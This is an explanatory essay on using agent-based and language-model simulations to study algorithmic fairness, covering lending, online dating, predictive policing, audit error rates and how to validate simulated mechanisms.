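Each approval adds 0.3 to the group's rate at once and about 0.04 one time unit later. A group that the bank keeps rejecting gets neither the boost nor the wealth, so it applies less and the bank learns less about it.

The bank learns its policy by trial and error. In one version, it also accounts for how its policy changes who applies. The table gives results for that version after 3,000 simulated periods, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the growth in men's average wealth divided by the growth in women's.

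| What the bank seeks | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of people who would repay | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal approval had little effect, because the bank soon satisfied it and went back to seeking profit. Men started out wealthier and applied more, so they received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at around 5 to 7 per cent, then fell to 1.8 per cent. An auditor comparing approval rates among creditworthy applicants would have found almost no difference between men and women, because those rates exclude women who had stopped applying.

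Under most objectives, the simpler version of the bank, which ignores its influence on applications, ended up approving nearly everyone who applied. It treated men and women alike, but men's wealth still grew about ten times as much as women's.

Palit and colleagues conclude that a bank should pursue equal wealth, a policy that kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. The comparison is tilted towards this policy because it is the only one in the table that penalises the wealth gap, which is also one of the main measures used to judge the policies. Access to loans is better evidence for it. Almost everyone received a loan at some point under this policy, whereas 15 to 26 per cent of each group never did under the equal-approval objectives.

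The simulation also leaves out the harm that worried Liu and colleagues. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults loses nothing, so lending can never make anyone poorer. This may partly explain why the profit-only bank, which came out best in FairSense, did so badly here. In FairSense, defaults lower the borrower's score and applicants don't become discouraged. The two studies also measure fairness differently. A regulator can't use either result to predict how a real profit-seeking bank would behave until somebody has measured how much defaults harm borrowers and how much rejections discourage people from applying.

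Creager and colleagues (2019) propose drawing all such models as causal diagrams, which would at least make these differences easier to see. The pool of applicants can also change for other reasons. In the simulation in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants belong to a social network and can opt out if they think the bank is unfair. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the economy can change who applies, whatever the bank does. A real fall in women's applications would therefore be consistent with Eutopia's mechanism but would not establish it.

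### Online dating: taking away the race filter

Most people form long-term relationships with someone of their own race, which helps keep neighbourhoods segregated and incomes unequal. Hutson and colleagues (2018) argued that dating sites could change this through their design. Anderson and colleagues (2014) doubted that giving people more opportunities to meet would be enough. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, built a simulation to explore the disagreement. They do not regard same-race relationships as wrong in themselves.

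Their site starts with 300 users and gains four a day for about five and a half years. Each user is one of two races and has several other traits, some of which only show when people meet. Users search by the trait they care about most, exchange messages, date online and then offline, and leave once they have a lasting relationship or have lost patience. At each step, both people decide whether to go on:

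```
chance of yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + t))
```

Here t grows with the time the two people have spent together, and m measures how well the other person's traits suit the user, from −1 (in no way) to 1 (in every way). The user guesses any unknown traits from stereotypes. The user says yes to a stranger 73 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 27 per cent of the time when m is −1.

Users' preferences change during the simulation. A good experience with someone of the same race makes race matter more to the user, and a bad one makes it matter less. Their preferences also move towards the site's norms while they use it, and towards those of the wider society when they date offline.

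| Change to the site | Interracial share of lasting relationships |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Users cannot filter by race | 18.3% |
| Searches also return profiles that leave the chosen trait blank | About 14% |
| The site encourages users to disregard race | About 14.5% |

Letting users search by more traits added another two or three points. Discouraging attention to race added four points on its own but less than three once the race filter was removed, so the effects of the changes were not additive.

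The interracial share of relationships rose partly because the total fell. Removing the race filter cut the number of lasting relationships by almost 20 per cent, because many users wanted a partner of their own race and now had more trouble finding one. For every 1,000 relationships before the change, 105 were interracial. Afterwards there were about 800, of which about 146 were interracial, a gain of around 40 interracial relationships and a loss of around 240 same-race ones. Users also spent 19.0 per cent of their time in offline relationships, down from 24.2 per cent, which would matter to a company that depends on satisfied customers.

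Encouraging users to disregard race made them care less about it on the site, but they drifted back towards society's norms once they were dating offline. As their standards kept changing, relationships that had started well broke up, and some users gave up before finding a partner.

Suppose a real dating site removed the race filter for a random half of its users and counted messages for a week. It might well find more messages between users of different races, but the count would not measure breakups or how many people left the site. Users in the two halves would also message each other, so the change would affect the comparison group too. Ionescu and colleagues suggest using simulations to decide which experiments are worth running, and this example supports their suggestion.

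The results also depend on the modellers' assumptions about society. Removing the filter helped less when users could guess race from other traits, such as taste in music. Discouraging attention to race helped most when norms strongly influenced preferences. Ionescu and colleagues took some settings from research on dating and varied others across 3,000 runs, but they did not compare the outcome with any real site. The model shows that either side of the original dispute could be right, depending on facts about users that it does not establish.

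### Judging a path instead of a moment

In all these cases, a decision that looks fair on a given day can be part of a process that looks unfair. Research on fairness has mostly tried to define an ideally fair state and bring systems closer to it. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), Sina Fazelpour, Zachary Lipton and David Danks argue that this approach neglects what happens on the way, and that people should judge the whole path of change that a system sets off. They would consider how the path unfolds over time, how well it would hold up if circumstances changed, and how the people judging it have chosen to describe it.

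The hiring example shows why it matters how a gap closes. Suppose 1,000 women apply every year, and two policies each remove a ten-point gap in interview rates by the eleventh year. Under one policy, the gap shrinks by a point a year, and women lose 550 interviews in total. Under the other, the gap stays at ten points for ten years and then vanishes, and women lose 1,000. Someone who compared only the first and eleventh years would see no difference between the policies.

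An auditor can measure a gap today but can only forecast how it will change over time. The forecast depends on the mechanism assumed, and FairSense and Eutopia rank the same kind of bank differently because they assume different mechanisms. This doesn't refute the argument, since later harms count whether or not anyone can predict them. But a regulator who adopted it would need to monitor a system for years, and could not rely on a simulation to approve it in advance.

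Examining the causal path can also show that the algorithm is the wrong thing to change. In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Aurora Zhang and Anette Hosoi (2024) modelled mortgage lending and found conditions under which every efficient approval cutoff preserves an existing gap in financial stability. They compared these cutoffs with interventions on circumstances outside the bank's control.

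In a simpler example of the same kind, 10 per cent of struggling households in each of two groups become secure each year. In group A, 5 per cent of secure households fall back each year. In group B, where families have fewer savings to get through a job loss, 10 per cent do. The share of households that are secure settles at 67 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B. If easier credit doubled the rate at which struggling households become secure in both groups, these shares would rise to 80 and 67 per cent, and most of the gap would remain. An emergency fund that halved group B's rate of falling back would close the gap. The bank could also close it by doubling the upward rate for group B alone, but it might have to make loans to group B that it would refuse to group A.

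Zhang and Hosoi found that the best intervention depends on how hard it is to change those outside circumstances and on how much a policymaker values equality relative to efficiency. Even someone who cares mainly about efficiency may have reason to direct help to the poorer group. They used real mortgage data but simulated the interventions, so they identified a way neutral lending could preserve inequality but did not show how much of any actual gap this explains.

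## How to tell whether a simulated mechanism is the real one

A simulation that reproduces a disparity shows one mechanism that could produce it, but other mechanisms could usually produce the same disparity. This is called equifinality. Suppose a police force has recorded 200 drug crimes in region A and 100 in region B, all of which officers found on patrol. Two simulations reproduce these figures exactly. In the feedback simulation, crime is equally common in both regions, but software sends twice as many patrols to A because A had more crimes on record to begin with. In the crime simulation, the force divides its patrols evenly and A has twice as much crime.

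| | Patrols (A / B) | Patrols that find a crime (A / B) | Recorded crimes (A / B) | Next year's records if patrols are even (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback simulation | 400 / 200 | 50% / 50% | 200 / 100 | 150 / 150 |
| Crime simulation | 300 / 300 | 67% / 33% | 200 / 100 | 200 / 100 |

The force's patrol logs could settle part of the matter, but neither researcher can settle it by running a program more often. If the logs show 400 patrols in A and 200 in B, the crime simulation is wrong about this force. The feedback simulation might be wrong too, because a commander could have sent the extra patrols to A in response to residents' complaints rather than the software's forecasts.

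Until someone checks whether its mechanism is the real one, each simulation is only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could have happened, with no evidence that it happened that way.

### The objection from the Anasazi

Grüne-Yanoff (2009), in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues that agent-based models of societies often cannot get beyond this stage. His example is the Anasazi model, in which simulated households farm an Arizona valley until most of them die or leave. He contrasts it with car crash simulations, in which engineers divide the car into small cells, measure each cell's properties, and calculate how the force of the impact travels through them. The laws of motion are well confirmed and the measurements come from the actual car, so the simulation can explain why the windscreen broke where it did. The Anasazi modellers had detailed estimates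 of the valley's soil and water, but nothing comparable for the rules by which households chose where to farm and when to move.

The model's fit to the archaeological record doesn't make up for this, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. The modellers got similar results when they simulated individuals of different ages instead of households. The first version of their household model produced far too many people. In the second, they let fertility, death and harvests vary between households, and picked the settings that came closest to the real population. They noted that adding more household attributes would bring it even closer. If a modeller can improve the fit by adding adjustable settings, a good fit is weak evidence for the rules.

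Support for the rules would have to come from elsewhere. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and they left no documents about how they made decisions. The modellers relied on studies of later Pueblo peoples and other farmers, but small farming societies differ widely in how much people share and help each other, which could matter a great deal in a famine. Living people in experiments might also behave differently from the Anasazi, and results from one situation might not carry over to another. The model applies the same rules to settlers arriving in an empty valley, to their descendants crowding onto poor land, and to families fleeing a collapse. Grüne-Yanoff argues that if researchers ran experiments on all of these situations, the simulation would add nothing.

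The last step of that objection goes too far, because experiments could establish how one household responds to a bad harvest without showing what a valley full of such households would do over 500 years. The rest of the objection is strong, but it applies less to algorithmic systems than to the Anasazi. Part of the process in hiring, lending or predictive policing is software. Its developers know its rules, and an auditor may be able to run it. The other part is people. Assumptions about how they react need evidence, as they did for the Anasazi households, but researchers can observe these people.

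Grüne-Yanoff accepts that simulations can offer potential explanations. He thinks they do so by showing how the capacities of the parts could produce the behavior of the whole, not by listing possible histories, which are too numerous to be informative.

Zhao and colleagues give a more encouraging answer, drawn from the philosopher Robert Brandon. How-possibly explanations lie on a continuum with explanations of what actually happened, and an account moves toward the latter as people find evidence for the conditions it assumes. But Zhao and colleagues also cite the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, who points out that confirming a mechanism at one level opens new how-possibly questions at the next. For example, patrol logs could confirm that officers went to A twice as often but leave open whether the software or the commander sent them.

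The protocol *Understanding social context in HIV and drug use via community-informed computational modeling* (2025) illustrates what further evidence might consist of. The researchers can show that a pattern of sexual partnerships changes infection rates in their simulation by altering the pattern and holding everything else constant. To claim that the pattern explains real infection rates, they would also want to compare its fit with that of the leading rival explanations, accounting for the complexity of each, or to test it on data they had not used before. In the policing example, next year's records would provide such a test if the force divided its patrols evenly, because the two simulations give different forecasts for that case.

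### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues turned the idea of a continuum into a four-level scale. A model moves up one level each time the modeller adds a component that could turn out to be wrong. The table applies the scale to the employer whose filter learns from recruiters' choices.

| Level | What the modeller adds | At the employer | Zhao and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|
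| 0 | A simulation with stated rules | A program in which a filter and recruiters process forms | The Game of Life, in which counters on a grid survive or die depending on their neighbours |
| 1 | A defined target that the program reproduces | The interview gap grows from 3 to about 10 points in four rounds | Language models playing strategic games |
| 2 | A hypothesis, and a mapping from the program to the world | The program's update rule stands for the vendor's retraining on recruiters' choices | Schelling's model of segregation |
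| 3 | Evidence | The vendor's retraining records and the recruiters' actual choices | The Anasazi model |

The target comes first because a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. "The system becomes biased" is too vague a target, because nobody could tell whether the program had reproduced it. At level 1, the modeller may use any rules that produce the right result, including a line of code that widens the gap each round. Such a program may still be useful for forecasting while conditions stay the same, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the vendor stopped retraining the filter, because no part of it represents retraining. A level 2 model can be used to predict this, although the prediction is only as good as the hypothesis. Evidence comes last because facts support a model only once somebody has stated which parts of the program they bear on.

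Level 3 is a range, and models move up it as the evidence for them improves. The end point, which Zhao and colleagues call Ω, is a simulation that contains every mechanism behind the outcome and leaves no doubt that these mechanisms are the real ones. They consider this unreachable. Every simulation leaves out some finer detail, and when a forecast fails, researchers can't tell from the failure which of the model's many assumptions was wrong.

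The policing simulation by Ensign and colleagues is a good test of the scale. In their urn model, each crime that officers find in a region makes another patrol there more likely. The rules are complete, so the model passes level 0. It has a measurable target, a patrol share that diverges from a region's share of crime. This target came from an earlier simulation, since nobody had observed the divergence in a real department. The mapping is also clear, since each ball stands for a recorded incident and each draw for a day's decision about where to patrol.

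The evidence is harder to grade. Zhao and colleagues' checklist requires evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could in principle disconfirm it. The researchers used real incident records and estimates of drug crime in Oakland, but those figures would be the same whether or not officers' finds had ever changed a forecast, so they can't count for or against the feedback. The model therefore belongs at level 2, though a lenient grader might award level 3 for the use of real data. A comparison of police departments could raise the grade. If the hypothesis is right, records should become more concentrated where the software learns from officers' finds than where it learns only from residents' calls. Equal concentration in both would count heavily against the hypothesis.

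Graders disagree a lot in practice. Two reviewers independently graded 15 published simulations that used language models as agents. Zhao and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.207 at first and 0.255 when the same reviewers regraded the papers after the team had clarified the guidelines. In that second round, one reviewer put nine simulations at level 3 and the other put one there. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their definition of evidence was so broad that many papers reached the top level regardless of the quality of their evidence, and they recast the scale as a checklist.

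The Anasazi model shows the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues place it at level 3, while Grüne-Yanoff uses it as his main example of a model without adequate support. These assessments don't really conflict, because the tree rings and soil samples are evidence about the valley, while his criticism is about the households. A single grade hides this difference, so it would be more useful to know which parts of a model have evidence behind them.

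### Three tests of realism

Manzo and Sage break the question up in roughly this way. They describe three respects in which an agent-based model can be realistic:

- **Theoretical realism:** the rules for individuals come from sociological or psychological theory, ideally with experiments behind it, and not from the modeller's intuition.
- **Input realism:** the modeller measures the population, the connections between people and the other settings, using data from outside the model.
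- **Output realism:** the modeller compares the results with detailed data on the outcome, and not just with its general shape.

Few models attempt all three, but one built by a team led by Manzo does. The team wanted to know why new techniques spread faster among some potters in India and Kenya than among others of a different religious background, and suspected that the structure of family ties mattered. They took the model's rules from the theory of complex contagion, according to which people often adopt something new only after several of their contacts have done so. They measured the potters' kinship networks and put these into the model. Then they simulated adoption under different assumptions about imitation and learning, and compared the resulting adoption curves with the real ones.

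The effect of family networks depended on how the best-connected potters behaved, so the same kind of network could speed up the spread of a new technique in one group and slow it down in another. The curves alone would have been weak support for this, since another imitation rule might have fitted them too. But the researchers had also documented the central potters' behaviour in the field, which is the kind of independent evidence that Grüne-Yanoff found missing for the Anasazi.

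Simulations of algorithmic systems do less well, mostly on outputs:

| Simulation | Basis of the rules | Measured inputs | Outputs compared with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potters | Theory of complex contagion | Kinship networks | Yes |
| Policing in Oakland | Forecasts that follow past records | Incident records and estimated drug crime | No |
| One round of lending | A bank's profit calculation | Credit scores and repayment rates, but not the effect of a default on a score | No |
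| Online dating | Norms and stereotypes that shape preferences | Some settings from research on dating | No |

The entries in the last column are understandable, because the potters had already adopted the new techniques or declined to, whereas the policing, lending and dating models describe what would follow from a system or rule that nobody had tried in that form. To test these models' outputs, researchers would need years of records from a system in use, and its owner would have to share them.

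Manzo and Sage accept that no modeller can measure everything, an objection they attribute to Grüne-Yanoff among others. They reply that modellers can vary the unmeasured settings and see whether the conclusion changes. They add that experiments also depend on untestable assumptions, such as that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

Researchers can vary a simulation's settings to learn what to measure next, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score, but this doesn't give them the actual value. Varying the settings also can't reveal a missing rule. Someone could try every possible penalty for default in the lending model without discovering that rejected applicants may stop applying, because the model doesn't represent the decision to apply.

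### Using simulated worlds to test statistical methods

Researchers can also use simulations to test whether a statistical method can detect a mechanism they have programmed. For this purpose, the simulation doesn't have to be accurate about any particular place.

In *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* (2016), Zachrison, Iwashyna and colleagues applied the test that Manzo and Sage describe to the dispute over friends and health. Influence means that people grow more like their friends, and homophily means that they choose friends who are already like them. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had used a regression designed for repeated measurements to argue that obesity spreads through social ties.

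In the basic simulation, 30 people each had one friend and a natural tendency to gain up to two pounds a month. The researchers could switch on influence, which pulled people's weights towards their friends' weights. They could also switch on homophily, which made people more likely to choose a friend of similar weight. They recorded everyone's weight every two years for ten years and fitted this equation:

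```
person's weight now = a × friend's weight now
                      + b × person's previous weight
                      + c × friend's previous weight + error
```

Following Christakis and Fowler, they took a statistically significant value of a as evidence of influence and a significant value of c as evidence of homophily. They ran 2,000 simulations for each row of the table. If the method worked, the values in the last column would be about 5 per cent.

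| What the regression was looking for | Other process | Found when present | Found when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | No homophily | 100% | 9% |
| Influence | Homophily | 100% | 9.5% |
| Homophily | No influence | 9.5% | 9% |
| Homophily | Influence | 100% | 100% |

The regression was good at detecting influence but useless for detecting homophily. A significant result for influence should move someone from even odds to odds of about 11 to 1 that influence was present. When there was no influence, the regression found homophily about equally often whether or not it was present, and when there was influence, it found homophily every time. More data would not have helped, because in a version with 1,000 people and no influence, the regression detected only 3 per cent of the cases of homophily.

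This doesn't show that Christakis and Fowler were right about obesity. The simulated people had no missing records and no shared surroundings, such as a school canteen, that might make friends gain weight together. They chose friends by weight, which the regression included, whereas critics had worried most about hidden traits that affect both friendship and weight. Zachrison and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which friendships between similar people lasted longer, which alone could create the appearance of influence. The good result for influence is therefore provisional. The bad result for homophily is more secure, because a method that fails under simple conditions with perfect records is unlikely to succeed under more complicated ones.

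### How often a fairness audit is wrong

Real cases can't show how often an audit gives the wrong verdict, because nobody knows for certain which real systems are fair. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore audits simulated cities. Each had 800 residents, some of whom belonged to a protected group concentrated in certain areas. A decision system gave each person a good or bad outcome. In the fair cities, people of equal merit had the same chance of a bad outcome in every area. In the unfair ones, their chance was higher in areas where more of the protected group lived.

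The audit matches people of similar merit and calculates a score:

```
score = sum of (w × d × c) / sum of w      (over all matched pairs)
```

Here w measures how similar the two people are in merit, and d is the difference between their areas in the probability that a resident belongs to the protected group. The value of c is 1 if the person in the area with the higher probability got the bad outcome and the other person didn't, and 0 otherwise. Even a fair city scores above zero, since some pairs will have c = 1 by chance, so the auditor has to decide how high a score must be to count as unfair.

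This is difficult because outcomes can cluster for innocent reasons, such as a local labour market. In some cities, the clusters happen to coincide with the areas where the protected group lives, so a fair system looks unfair. The table gives results for cities with innocent clustering. The auditors aimed to flag 5 per cent of fair cities.

| What the auditor knows about merit and areas | How the auditor sets the threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
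|---|---|---|---|
| True values | Assumes that only merit affects fair outcomes | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| True values | Borrows it from cities without clustering | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values | Calculates it for each city | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | Borrows it from cities without clustering | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | Calculates it for each city | 3.4% | 22.4% |

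To calculate a city's own threshold, the auditor fits a model of a fair system to that city, allowing for some smooth regional variation, and uses it to generate 499 sets of outcomes. The city is flagged as unfair if its observed score is higher than about 95 per cent of the scores from those sets. One fair city scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but below its own threshold of 0.0508. An unfair city scored 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold but above its own threshold of 0.0396. Because the fair city scored higher than the unfair one, no single threshold could have classified both correctly.

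Larger audits can make a false assumption more harmful. When auditors assumed that only merit affects fair outcomes, they wrongly flagged 11.0 per cent of fair cities with 400 residents, 16.4 per cent with 800 and 21.4 per cent with 1,600. With more data, auditors are more likely to detect that a fair city doesn't match their assumption, and they mistake the mismatch for unfairness.

The most realistic audit, in the last row, misses more than three quarters of unfair cities. If half of all cities are unfair, a flagged city has an 87 per cent chance of being unfair. A flag is therefore strong evidence of unfairness, but a city that passes still has a 45 per cent chance of being unfair. Jafta and colleagues recommend that auditors report a pass as weak evidence of fairness.

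These rates depend on the simulated cities, in which unfairness varied by neighbourhood and never by a person's own group membership. They also depend on a judgement about how much regional variation is legitimate. When auditors knew the true values, allowing for finer regional patterns cut the share of unfair cities they caught from 46.6 to 14.6 per cent. Outcome data can't settle that judgement, so Jafta and colleagues want regulators to make it before anyone looks at the outcomes. They also stress that a flag doesn't prove that discrimination caused the disparity, so the auditor still has to find the mechanism.

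### Inputs that a simulation cannot supply

Simulations can be used to check statistical methods, but they also depend on them. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* (2012) suggests that running the same agents with and without an exposure may bypass Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. That is true inside the program. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's basic criticism, in a 2015 commentary, was that modellers must specify how much each cause changes each effect, and finding that out for real people is the problem causal inference exists to solve. *Simulating hierarchical data to assess the utility of ecological versus multilevel analyses* (2025) similarly requires modellers to set parameters that reflect the true causal processes at every level of the data.

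*Causal evidence in health decision making* (2022) points out that models for medical decisions often take their inputs from studies that report only associations, so any confounding in those studies carries over into the model.

In 2017, Eleanor Murray, Hernán and three colleagues compared agent-based models with the parametric g-formula, a statistical method that fits equations to one population's data and uses them to calculate what would happen if everyone there received a given treatment. They simulated populations that differed in how common an unknown cause of death was, and used each method to estimate the risk of dying within a year. Both methods gave correct estimates when all the inputs came from the population being studied. When any of the agent-based model's inputs came from a different population, its estimates of mortality were biased, and its estimates of the treatment's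 effect often were too, even when the treatment had no effect.

Lending shows how this can happen when people behave by the same rules everywhere. Suppose borrowers with a certain credit score repay 90 per cent of the time if they have savings and 60 per cent of the time if they don't, and the bank has no record of savings. In town 1, half of these borrowers have savings, so 75 per cent repay. In town 2, only a fifth do, and 66 per cent repay. With the changes used earlier, a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, the average effect of a loan on a borrower's score is:

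```
town 1:   75 × 0.75 − 150 × 0.25 = +18.75
town 2:   75 × 0.66 − 150 × 0.34 =  −1.5
```

A modeller who simulated town 2 with the repayment rate from town 1 would conclude that loans help these borrowers, when on average the loans harm them slightly. The causal diagram is the same in both towns, and checking the model's rules would not reveal the mistake.

The comparison by Murray and colleagues is a little hard on agent-based models, because it used the g-formula only for the population that supplied the data. The g-formula would have similar trouble if researchers applied its estimates to another population. The problem comes from borrowing inputs, which modellers often do because people turn to simulations precisely when they lack data on the place or policy they care about. A mechanism is also of limited use for extrapolation, because knowing how lending affects credit scores in one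 town helps with another only if somebody measures what differs between them.

### Before a simulation guides policy

Policymakers have sometimes acted on simulations before anyone had established what the simulations were suitable for. Zhao and colleagues cite the Imperial College London model that projected huge numbers of COVID-19 deaths in Britain if the country took no severe measures. The model quickly influenced several governments, although the team had not yet published its code. Later analysis suggested that it may have been suitable only for illustration.

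Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that certain conditions should be met before simulations are used in policy. They write about simulations that use language models as agents, but most of their argument applies to any simulated population. Nobody can check a forecast for a policy that never went ahead, and the historical data may result from discrimination. For example, a policing simulation that matches past arrests may have matched the habits of the police. Even an accurate simulation can be dangerous. A good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government to improve services for them or to deport them more efficiently.

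Their first precondition is that nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. It should not have a significant role in policy unless its developers have checked it against the community's own reports as well as historical data, involved the community in producing the data used to set it up, and disclosed the differences between people that it can't capture. Once an imperfect figure enters the official record, later modellers may adopt it as their baseline.

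The second precondition is participation by the people whom a model represents. They should help to choose the scenarios, the behavioural assumptions and the outcomes it measures, and should be able to challenge the interpretation before anyone acts on it. This can improve the evidence as well as the politics. Oakland's residents, for example, could have told Ensign and colleagues something about how readily people in different neighbourhoods report crime. Luo and colleagues count any conflict between a model's results and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strong, since residents can be wrong about things they don't see, such as drug use across a whole city, but a conflict is a good reason to investigate both the model and the reports.

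The third is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the commissioning party should not control the validation. People affected by the decision need a way to contest it. In the United States, they can challenge a policy that falls hardest on a protected group, but only if they can trace the decision to somebody. Using a simulation can divide responsibility among the developer, the agency and the legislators so that no one is accountable for the decision.

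Almost none of the fairness simulations in policing and lending would meet these conditions. Researchers can still use those simulations to decide what to measure or which small trial to run, since the conditions are meant for simulations that inform consequential decisions. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish and keep updating reports on how they built and validated each simulation, who should interpret it, and how people have used it.

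## Simulations with language models as the people

In the simulations of teams, patrols and loans, the modeller wrote down how each person would behave. One line of code made the employees in the ten-person team recommend former colleagues of their own sex, and anyone who doubted the result could find that line and change it. Some researchers now use a language model to decide how people behave, giving it a description of a person and a situation and asking what the person does. An ordinary program carries out the answer, updates the situation and prompts the model about the next person. The approach spread after 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small virtual town with characters controlled this way.

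### When nobody writes the rule

Suppose the modeller deletes the line about recommendations and prompts the language model with "You are an engineer and a colleague has left. Whom do you recommend?" After many runs, most of the teams are all male. The model may have learned from its training text that men recommend men, which is the mechanism the modeller had in mind. But it may instead associate engineers with men, whoever makes the recommendation. Or it may have matched the prompt to a textbook case of segregation and reproduced the known result. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) calls this last possibility data leakage, since the training text includes the research that the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

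The modeller can test some of these explanations, for example by changing the job to nursing, but can't find the right one by reading the program. Larooij and Törnberg think it is virtually impossible to determine why a language model gives a particular output. Zhao and colleagues note that companies insert hidden instructions into their commercial models and update them without notice, so the same simulation may behave differently a month later.

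Developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which can make a simulation less accurate. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of business leaders in which a model might make half of the simulated chief executives women, although 90 per cent of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024. A researcher who used such a model to simulate recruiters might find no bias because the developer had trained it out of the model, and this result would not show whether real recruiters are biased.

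### What believable behaviour is evidence of

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interacted. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective. People or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable, or the researchers pointed out a loose resemblance to a familiar social pattern. Fifteen of the 35 used only subjective checks.

If judges cannot tell simulated employees' recommendations from real ones, the model can write like an employee. But judges who read the recommendations one at a time could approve two simulations with very different results, because one man recommending another is equally believable whether employees recommend their own sex every time or only half the time. In the ten-person team, employees who always recommend their own sex produce a single-sex team in over 99 per cent of runs, compared with 0.2 per cent when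 they do so half the time.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about agents that can remember facts or stay in character. In an older agent-based model, an agent that failed to follow its rule was a programming error, so nobody would have presented working agents as support for a theory of society. Showing that the agents work is necessary, but it doesn't show that their interactions produce the outcome in the way that people's do. (A simulation with only believability behind it reaches level 1 on the Mechanism Plausibility Scale.)

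About half of the 35 studies compared some part of their simulation with outside data, but often the wrong part. Some researchers simulated social networks to study how a platform's algorithm affects its users, then checked whether the agents' posts resembled real posts in style. Larooij and Törnberg argue that these researchers should have checked how the agents respond to what they see, since the algorithm affects users through their responses. One team that checked responses found that its agents followed earlier likes and dislikes on Reddit more readily than people do.

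An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), adds that most of the studies used a single run, so their results may be due to chance. It also questions whether language models suit the other traditional use of agent-based models, as thought experiments. Schelling's model is informative because its rules are simple enough to understand completely, which is not true of a language model.

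### The case for using them

Anthis and colleagues agree that most of these problems exist but think researchers can solve them. They cite a study in which researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Their other main example covers 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted the average effects of the treatments better than members of the public did, and about as well as experts where experts had made forecasts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects, which corresponds to about 83 per cent of the variation, not the 91 per cent that Anthis and colleagues report. This is still a strong result, but it provides little evidence about simulations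 in which agents interact, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast how people would respond, and survey respondents do not usually influence one another.

Anthis and colleagues list "alienness" among the remaining problems, meaning that a model can match human behaviour through processes unlike human ones. Another problem is a lack of variety. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it limits which claims such simulations can support.

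A lack of variety can change a collective outcome completely, even if the average is right. Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a complaint about the hiring filter. One will sign alone, another will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten sign. On average they need 4.5 colleagues to go first, but if every employee needed 4.5, nobody would sign.

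Anthis and colleagues recommend these simulations for now mainly for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where mistakes do less harm. An auditor might use one to look for confusing wording in test applications before sending them to employers. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar use at a university, where an emergency-planning team helped design simulations for a year. The planners doubted the forecasts, but mistakes in the simulated evacuations reminded them of things they knew but had not written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

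### RePair: adding one sentence and measuring the change

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, try to bring back a rule that the modeller can add and remove. (This is a different Liu from the author of the lending study.) They demonstrate their method, RePair, on a simulated residential block in mid-century America, where each agent is a white or Black household. It has four steps:

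1. **Calibrate a baseline world.** Before testing any rule, the researchers adjust the simulation until the relevant behaviour can occur and the outcome has room to rise or fall. When households could do as many things as they liked in each period, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. When they had to pick one action, such decisions appeared in all six. The researchers also discovered that the program was ignoring some decisions to move, and repaired it. They then froze the settings, so that they could not adjust the world to favour a rule.
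2. **State a mechanism as one sentence and register a prediction.** The sentence for prejudice is "Your family would rather not live beside families unlike yourselves." The prediction is that it will widen the gap between the rates at which white and Black households leave. The researchers also prepare paraphrases that keep the same meaning.
3. **Compare matched runs.** Each run with the sentence has a partner without it that uses the same language model, background descriptions and starting conditions.
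4. **Inspect the record of behaviour.** The program logs every prompt and answer, so the researchers can check whether the agents did what the mechanism requires, and in what order.

The effect of a rule is an average over the matched pairs:

```
effect = average of  s × (gap with the sentence − gap without it)
```

Here s is 1 if the researchers predicted a wider gap and −1 if they predicted a narrower one, so a positive effect is always in the predicted direction.

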